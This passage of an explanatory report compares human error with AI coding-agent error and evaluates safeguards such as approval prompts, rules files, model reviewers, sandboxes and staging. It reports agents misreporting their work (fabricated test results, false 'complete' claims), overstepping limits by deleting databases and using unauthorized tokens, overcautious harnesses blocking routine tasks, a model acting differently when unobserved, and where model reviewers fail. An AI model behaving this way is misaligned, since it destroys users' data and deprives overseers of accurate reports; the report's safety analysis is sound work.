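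The comparison isn't quite fair, because the fresh copies had to answer a question that nobody asked during the run. This could explain the 27%, but not the 72%. The model seems to have been able to interpret each piece of evidence correctly until it had a plan and a story to fit the evidence into.

Human operators do this too. The Helios crew apparently mistook a cabin pressure warning for one they heard before every flight, and the marine engineers in the supertanker simulation accepted explanations that only partly fitted. But some of the model's answers are harder to explain as sincere misunderstandings. When it admitted that harm was possible and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

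A blunt enough cue did change the model's behavior. When the researchers added a line to the preceding result saying that the machine it had reached was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. In the UK experiment, by contrast, 16 pieces of information had no effect. They were part of a long summary rather than the latest result, so their position may explain the difference, as it did for the reminders, but the two tasks also differed in other ways.

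These failures appear to be rare, and newer models fail this way less often. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe as its four incidents. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

### Who notices an agent's errors

After causing harm, agents often carry on as if nothing had happened. Some of Zhong and colleagues' reports of file damage and leaks show how the agent reacted. In 68% of these it carried on, in 21% it acknowledged the harm, and in 11% it misreported what had happened, for example by making up test results or recovery steps. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

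The 21% from Zhong's reports isn't directly comparable to the 86% of errors that participants in Rizzo's database experiment caught, because Zhong's reports, like the pilots' incident reports, leave out most errors that the agent corrected before anyone complained. Suppose agents made 1,000 errors, corrected 900 unprompted, and left 100 that led to reports with the reactions above. They would have noticed at least 92% of their errors. If they had made only those 100 errors, the reports would be the same, but the agents could have noticed as few as 21%.

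The 21% is also an imperfect measure of detection, since an agent may apologize only after the user has pointed out the damage. In addition, the reports include demonstrated attacks, in which someone deliberately tried to misuse the agent, whereas nobody was trying to trick Rizzo's participants.

The 20,574 coding sessions are better evidence of who corrects agents in ordinary work. They contained 16,118 breakdowns, of which 1,504 (9.33%) were visibly resolved. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%.

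This last figure isn't a self-detection rate either. Tang and colleagues counted only breakdowns that a developer objected to, so an error that the agent fixed first would normally not appear. The study does show that developers bear much of the work of noticing. Most of the breakdowns cost them only time and trust, and just 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse. (The model that labelled the severity agreed with human experts in only 64% of a sample, so these counts are rough.)

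Agents did better with mistakes that tend to produce an error message, such as malformed commands and wrong paths. The share of self-corrections for these was 20.21%. The paper describes this as a share of all such breakdowns, but that would be about 93 cases, more than the 45 self-corrections in the whole study, so it is presumably a share of those resolved. Pilots benefit in the same way when a flight computer rejects an entry.

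More informative feedback seems to help further. Zhong and colleagues gave agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, using a file system that could show what each command had changed. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, the changes seemed to serve the agents' goals, so they left them in place, as people often do with their own mistakes.

In 22.58% of the breakdowns in the coding sessions, the agent misreported its progress, typically by saying that something worked when the developer could see that it didn't. This share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, even though breakdowns became less frequent overall. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code and apparent completion because honest reporting is harder to measure. People also confidently report steps they haven't checked. Airline pilots, for example, sometimes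 call a switch "set" without looking at it.

### A fair test of people and models

METR's comparison of people and models measured whether they completed a task, not whether they noticed a danger on the way. The three tests of risk knowledge come closer, but they had no human group. A fair experiment could combine the two approaches:

1. Build a simulated company network and a long series of ordinary maintenance jobs. In a few of them, make the obvious command destructive, for example because a standby database has become the primary.
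2. Give each dangerous job a harmless twin that differs in one fact. Otherwise a participant who refused everything would get a perfect score.
3. Give administrators and agents the same instructions, access and screen contents. Tell neither group that the study is about dangerous commands, and ask afterwards whether they suspected it.
4. Record whether each participant checks the relevant fact before acting, notices an error while it is still reversible, notices it later, and reports it accurately.
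5. Ask other administrators, and fresh sessions of the same models, whether each command would be dangerous. This would measure the gap between stating and acting in both groups.

If people ran the destructive command in 10% of the dangerous jobs and a model did so in 5%, the researchers would need about 430 attempts from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Sixty administrators with eight dangerous jobs each would provide 480, though attempts by the same person aren't fully independent. Runs of the same model aren't fully independent either, so 480 of them can show how that model behaves on those jobs but not how agents behave in general.

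The results could also help decide between the human-like and alien views. Models should most often fail the same jobs as administrators if the models' errors are human-like, but largely different jobs if those errors are alien. The researchers could also check whether two runs of one model fail the same jobs more often than two administrators do.

Keeping the test secret may be the hardest condition to meet. An administrator who suspects a test will be more careful, and a model may be too. Researchers could partly get around this by basing the simulation on recordings of real work, with private data removed.

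### Comparison by mechanism

| Mechanism | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Interruptions and habit draw it away from familiar information | Information in the input can have little influence, especially if it isn't recent |
| Memory | People forget steps, but may remember an accident for years | The harness may drop an instruction, and a new session starts without the old one's experience unless something saved it |
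| Cues | Sights, sounds, delays and a vague sense that something is wrong | Only what the harness passes to the model |
| Feedback | Often immediate, as when a typist feels a wrong key | Usually arrives after the command has finished, and may be blank |
| Fatigue | Grows over a shift and requires rest | No bodily tiredness, but performance can decline in long sessions |
| Fear of consequences | Encourages caution, but also discourages people from admitting errors | No job or personal safety at stake, so caution has to come from training or instructions |
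| Speed | Slow enough for people to stop some errors partway | Often too fast for anyone to step in, but checks take very little time |

Agents only partly resemble tired people. In one study that Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed, agents succeeded at 40% to 50% of short web tasks but fewer than 10% when the same tasks came after a long history, even though the input still contained the information they needed. Unlike GitLab's engineer, who was still working late at night, an agent can start over in seconds. But a summary of the earlier work may carry the original error into the new session. In the Mythos 5 run, the model acknowledged possible harm much more often when asked after one such summary, but almost never did after another.

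Aviation's reporting schemes promise anonymity or waive penalties partly because people fear blame. Mythos 5 showed something similar to an audience effect. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that the operators wouldn't read them, and in 13% otherwise. Anthropic describes the effect as fairly small. An agent's account of its own conduct can therefore depend on who it expects to read it, though this doesn't show that the model felt fear.

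An agent's speed makes it much harder to stop a bad command. The PocketOS agent deleted the database in nine seconds, so a person watching would have had to understand the request within that time to intervene. But an agent could also display the machine's name and role before every deletion, which would add about a second, whereas an administrator who had to do this a hundred times a day would soon stop reading the output.

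## Which human safeguards work for agents

Whether a human safeguard still works for agents depends largely on who or what does the checking and whether they have the necessary facts.

### Approval prompts

An approval prompt is a soft block, so it protects people only if they read it. The person approving an agent's commands can still become habituated to the prompts, and an agent may ask for dozens or hundreds of approvals a day.

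Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August 2026. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were presumably harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. One reason may be that a plan tells users what the agent is trying to do, though they may also simply disagree with plans more often than with single commands.

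A better test is to plant commands that people ought to reject. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so developers with something to lose would probably do better. Anthropic also used the result to justify letting a model approve commands by default. The decline during sessions is consistent with habituation, though the testers may also have been getting tired.

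Even an attentive user can't always judge a prompt. In 31 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the prompt displayed a command without showing what it would do to the user's files. If the command runs a setup script, for example, the user has to open the script to find out. In another 80 reports, the agent acted without a prompt, often because the user had turned prompts off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. According to The Decoder, new users let everything run in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users do so more often.

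Confirmation prompts might work better if they were rarer and harder to dismiss. Typing a patient's initials prevented more wrong-patient orders than a single click did, so researchers could test making users type a database's name before an agent deletes it.

### Written rules and checklists

People need written rules and checklists partly because they forget. Agents don't tire of reading a rule, but they may ignore it, and the harness may drop it from a long session. A rule can also supply a fact the agent never had, and the evidence for this use is encouraging.

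Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three coding agents 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Many of the requests were ambiguous. One was to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without specifying that the agent should delete only the user's own. Of 384 runs, 91 ended with changes outside the permitted scope. When the researchers specified in each request which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs.

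The share of tasks that ended in the correct state also rose, from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for OpenAI's Codex. However, the researchers wrote the statements from the answer key, so the statements were always complete and correct. A user who forgets to mention other people's files in a request may also forget them when writing a rule.

Standing rules are harder to get right. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested a 278-word rules file with four coding agents, after depositing the hypotheses and analysis code. The agents worked on small software projects with the file, without it, or with a neutral file of the same length, and hidden tests checked the results.

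One agent, Codex, passed 99.0% of hidden tests without the rules file and 67.7% with it. The file told agents to do exactly what the task asked, but also to add a safeguard against repeated requests in places such as payment calls. Codex added the safeguard where the task hadn't asked for it, which broke the expected behavior. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported the task complete while failing more than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests had passed, so it had misunderstood what the rule required. The other three agents read the same file, and their scores fell by less than 2.5 percentage points, if at all.

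Dhuri also tempted three of the agents with forbidden shortcuts, but they tried them too rarely for a useful comparison (three of 45 runs without the rules and two of 45 with them, when a separate filter was also in place). In five projects that contained an access token the agent had not been given, one agent used the token to reach the service every time without the rules. With a rule against using such credentials, it never reached the service that way, although the filter had to block one attempt. The difference is suggestive, but five runs are too few to rely on.

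Users may also believe a rule is in force when it isn't. Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, reconstructed 30 incidents from public reports about coding agents. In 17 of them, a control existed but the user couldn't see what it covered or what enforced it. One user kept safety rules in a project's subfolder, as the product's documentation allowed. The harness loaded them only when the agent opened a file in one way, but the agent edited the files in a different way, so the rules weren't loaded. A corrupted file reached the backups before anybody noticed.

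No trial seems to have randomly assigned checklists to agents, as Arriaga's team did with surgical teams. Like pilots, agents might call an item "checked" without looking. A harness can avoid this by running the check itself and putting the result, such as "db1, primary", into the model's input just before the command. Timing probably matters, since Anthropic's reminder about scope stopped Mythos 5 far more often when it appeared immediately before the next step than when it appeared three steps earlier.

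### Model reviewers

A second person's check is most useful when it is independent of the first person's. Several coding agents now come with a second model that approves or blocks commands in place of the user. This model doesn't get tired, and Anthropic's reviewer blocked the same share of dangerous commands however long the session was. It is less clear that the second model is independent of the agent it checks.

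Anthropic shows its reviewer the user's messages and the agent's commands but withholds the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Similarly, a nurse can keep a dose check independent by working out the dose before hearing a colleague's answer. The reviewer's quick first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever was blocked. In Anthropic's tests, the second pass reduced false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

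The 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Reviewers did much worse on Yang's ambiguous tasks. While the agents were working, their reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. They blocked permitted actions about as often as forbidden ones, so there was no good evidence that they could tell the two apart. Yang and colleagues then had the reviewers judge the same actions again, with and without the scope statements:

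| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | Scope stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | Scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that made them out of scope appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had seen, so no reviewer could have known it. Stronger models didn't reliably help either. One of them, Claude Opus 5.5, cut the misses from 10 to 1 out of 24 only because it refused to give verdicts and the product treats a refusal as a block. It also blocked 134 of 224 harmless actions in another set of tasks, compared with 23 for the usual model.

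In the experiment with paid testers, by contrast, Anthropic's reviewer stopped 89% of the planted commands. Those commands were clearly dangerous, whereas Yang's were mostly ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target. The GitLab deletion was the same kind of mistake as Yang's, so a reviewer would probably have approved it unless it knew which machine was the primary.

A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so Anthropic's reviewer, which doesn't see earlier results, can't tell whose job it is. In Yang's comparison of models under a common procedure, reviewers given the scope missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations without the results and 4% with them. One reason Anthropic leaves the results out is that they can contain text planted by an attacker. Software that looked up the job's owner and passed on only that fact might avoid much of the problem.

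Even a reviewer with the right facts may not act on them. In one of Yang's runs, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorized but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. It usually mentioned in its reasons that the action was small or reversible.

The best available figures on overlapping errors compare a model with people. Anthropic's totals for the 1,053 planted commands imply this breakdown:

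| | Model blocked | Model allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

People caught 14.6% of the commands the model blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so the two tended to miss the same commands. When the model missed a command, the person also missed it 95% of the time, whereas the high-dependence formula used for nuclear plants would predict 93%. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the model alone.

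There seems to be no published figure for how often two models make the same reviewing errors. Copies of one model would presumably share the most errors. But Qwen Code's reviewer, which was the same model as its agent, missed a smaller share than Codex's reviewer, which was a different model from its agent. In these tasks, the missing information mattered more than the choice of model. George's colleagues had the same problem with the firewall, because several experts depended on what he told them. Nine models judged the same actions in Yang's experiment, so comparing their misses one by one would measure the overlap directly.

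### Hard limits and narrow permissions

A hard limit doesn't depend on anyone recognizing danger, so it should work as well for an agent as for a person. In Dhuri's experiment, a simple filter with no AI in it stopped all 11 forbidden requests that agents sent through it. The filter worked regardless of whether an agent had read the rules or how it understood them.

However, the limit has to cover the harmful effect, not just one way of causing it. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which a harness had judged commands by their wording, which doesn't reliably show what they do to files. A limit can also fail outright. In one of Yan's cases, a user of Google's Gemini CLI wrote rules against deleting branches, which are separate lines of work in a project's history. The product listed 14 such rules as active, but the agent deleted a branch twice. Only three of Yan's 30 incidents involved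 a hard limit that failed like this, but they are a good reason to test a limit with a harmless action it should block.

Sandboxes, which are restricted areas enforced by the operating system, also block some of an agent's work. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex runs in a sandbox without network access by default. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative example from OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions had to leave the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the 720 would have interrupted the user. With a model reviewer, 713 went ahead and seven were denied. The agent found a safer alternative in four of the denied cases and asked the user in the other three.

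Some harnesses refuse more than others. In Zhong's test of 112 routine file tasks, Gemini CLI completed only 75%, mostly because its built-in policy blocked access to files outside the project folder. It completed 55% of the tasks involving such files, while Claude Code, which asks the user instead, completed 97%.

When a limit blocks their work, users often remove it. Sandboxes that got in the way of legitimate work or left important files exposed contributed to 41 of Zhong's reports. One user turned off deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. As with the traders' limits, a temporary exception should expire automatically.

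Narrow permissions cause less trouble when an agent's job rarely requires it to change anything. Amazon's Kiro team uses an agent to diagnose faults in its live service, and 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information (Somarouthu, 2026, *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*). A read-only credential would cover nearly all of this work, leaving few actions for a person to approve. An agent that repairs software has to make changes, so the same restriction would block it much more often.

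Separate credentials let a system treat an agent differently from the person who started it. RedMonk's *Inside the AWS Agent Toolkit with Liam Greenamyre* (2026) describes AWS access controls that can distinguish human actions from agent actions, and isolated accounts where agents can work safely. At PocketOS, a token limited to managing web domains would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent had decided. Nobody seems to have measured how many accidents separate credentials prevent across many companies.

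### Two-person approval and the Kiro outage

In December 2025, an outage hit an AWS service that customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported that it lasted 13 hours and followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, which summarizes the newspaper's report, unnamed employees said that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Kiro normally needs two people's approval to push changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which allowed more access than expected.

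Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was brief, affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

The two accounts disagree more about blame than about what happened. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment. But its reply doesn't explain why the agent chose such a drastic repair, and an engineer might have tried a smaller fix first. An investigator using Ezell's framework would record both the permissions (a system factor) and the agent's decision.

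If the press account is right, the agent's permissions let it act without a second person's approval, so the outage doesn't show whether a second person would have recognized the danger. Two-person approval works for people only if nobody can make the change alone. An agent that inherits an engineer's permissions can bypass the procedure in any way the engineer could. Approval by the engineer who started the agent doesn't count as a second person's approval.

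AWS added mandatory reviews and training after outages linked to AI, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Says Access-Control Failures, Not AI Autonomy, Behind AWS AI-Linked Outages*. The reviews would be more reliable if the live system blocked any destructive change that lacked two recorded approvals. The second approver would also need to look at the live system, because requiring a second check doesn't ensure that it is independent. Hospital nurses, for example, seldom check independently even when the rules require a double check.

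Many developers have no colleague to ask. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes how Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not distinguish what was real from what was safe to delete, and it erased the live site and years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He wrote that he had removed safety checks by letting the agent both make the changes and carry them out. A solo developer could restore some of those checks by having the agent prepare a deletion, then reading the list of what it would remove before running it themselves.

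### Staging and undo

Undo helps people when the system has saved the earlier state and someone notices the error in time to use it. Agents often meet neither condition, because many commands delete files permanently and report nothing unusual. The file system in Zhong's experiment with hidden damage, called YoloFS, is meant to provide both. It works like this:

1. The agent runs a command as usual, but YoloFS stores the changes separately and leaves the original files alone.
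2. After each command, the agent receives a summary of the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to the state before the command and try another approach.
4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and decides whether to make them permanent. The agent can't do this itself.

Unlike Nagaraja's validation prototype, YoloFS shows which files each command changed.

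In each of the 11 tasks, an ordinary command damaged a small project. For example, a command to check the code for errors also deleted source files. Sometimes the agent could have foreseen the damage by reading a short script, and sometimes the program's source code wasn't available. The researchers didn't tell the agent to look for destructive changes.

Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In one of these, it saw that the error checker had deleted two files, reasoned that this was unusual for such a tool, and restored them.

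In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them:

- A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. The agent noted the deletion but treated it as a normal part of deployment.
- An installation script replaced the project's settings with defaults. The agent called the new settings "safe and expected for a dependency installation."
- A program for fixing configuration files overwrote two of them. The agent read both and took the changes for legitimate corrections.

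In each case, the damage resembled what the command was supposed to do, so little looked wrong. To notice it, the agent would have needed to know more about what the user intended, for example that the original source had to stay or that the old settings were deliberate. A scope statement like Yang's might have provided that information. YoloFS still held all three sets of changes, so the user could reject them.

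The test didn't measure whether users would reject them, because a script played the user. The projects also contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, so any damage was easy to spot. After a long session with hundreds of changed files, a person might approve the final list as casually as they approve individual commands.

Staging didn't hinder routine work. Claude Code succeeded at 99% of the 112 routine tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it, and the user had to step in an average of 0.4 times per task, down from 0.9. YoloFS could prompt the user less often because most changes were reversible. It still prompted before the agent opened files outside the project, because reading a secret can't be undone.

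YoloFS protects files on the user's own computer, so it wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database, which was on another company's servers. For a remote service, the nearest equivalent is to delay permanent deletion and keep backups that the agent can't reach with its credentials.

Stopping an agent is a poor safeguard. None of the users in Yan's 30 incidents reported noticing a problem before the action began, and 16 noticed only after it had done damage. Stopping often prevented the next step but left the user unsure what state the files were in. In one case, resuming a task displayed an older history as if it were current.

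### Training and incident reports

Training helps people by letting them practice and see the consequences. An agent usually starts a new session without the experience of the last one, so the developer has to teach it. Trębacz and colleagues mention that OpenAI trains its model to obey policy, but don't measure how many dangerous commands this prevents. In a replay of the same scenario, Anthropic's newer models caused severe harm less often than Mythos 5. This suggests that training can help, although the models may differ in other ways.

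Developers can also improve reviewers through something like practice. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's reviewer with simulated attacks and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic then improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the system it was protecting. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Unlike a hospital, which would have to retrain each nurse, a developer can give every copy of a reviewer the same improvement at once.

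Unlike a pilot, an agent has no license to lose, and its harness can record every command without its cooperation. But the people responsible for the agent can still fear blame, as the argument over Kiro suggests. A blame-free reporting scheme for agents would have to protect the engineers who run them and give companies a reason to report.

Anthropic designed its reviewer using examples from an internal log of its agents' misbehavior, which includes deleted branches and attempted changes to a live database. Blocked commands could be just as useful, because they are near misses that the harness records automatically. At Gusto, which uses the reviewer, about 10% of sessions included at least one blocked action. Some of those blocks will have been false alarms, so somebody would need to sort them before drawing lessons.

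Public registries are the closest thing to a shared reporting system. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including news reports and security advisories, and merged 115 duplicates. Each record needs a working source and a quotation that supports it. Unlike pilots' reports, these records can't include accidents that companies keep quiet.

A registry can still reveal what safety tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared theirs with a widely used set of 1,054 test cases and found that every case involved an attacker. None resembled the failures in the registry that happened without an attacker, such as the Replit deletion. Developers who relied on those tests alone would never check whether an agent deletes the wrong database by mistake. But the registry can't show which safeguards work, because reports seldom include enough detail about the controls in place.

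### How the safeguards compare

| Safeguard | Evidence from people | Evidence from agents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | Clinicians override about 80% of drug-interaction alerts | Users approve 97% of prompts; testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands | Weak when frequent; best kept for rare, serious actions |
| Written rules | They help only if people know and follow them | Stating the scope eliminated out-of-scope actions in one set of tasks, but a general rules file had mixed effects | Good for telling an agent the limits, unreliable for enforcing them |
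| Checklists | Surgical teams missed 6% of critical steps with a checklist and 23% without | No comparable trial | Promising if the harness runs the checks |
| Second reviewer | Hospital double checks are rarely independent and show little clear benefit | Models stopped 89% of clearly dangerous commands but only 7% to 46% of out-of-scope actions | Useful if the reviewer knows the limits and the target |
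| Hard limits and narrow permissions | Blocks stopped $248 billion of Citigroup's mistaken order, but looser limits let the rest through | A filter stopped all 11 forbidden requests, but sandboxes also block legitimate work | The best prevention, if someone sets the right limits and tests them |
| Two-person approval | It depends on an independent second check | Kiro's permissions reportedly let it act without the usual approvals | Works only if the system enforces it |
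| Staging and undo | A chance snapshot saved most of a day's data at GitLab | The agent undid hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks, and the other 3 stayed reversible | The best way to recover files; other systems need their own version |
| Training | Practice improves error detection | Newer models did less harm in one replay, and a reviewer improved after tests | Helpful, but no guarantee |
| Incident reporting | Reports reveal hazards but not error rates | A registry exposed gaps in safety tests | Useful for choosing what to test and repair |
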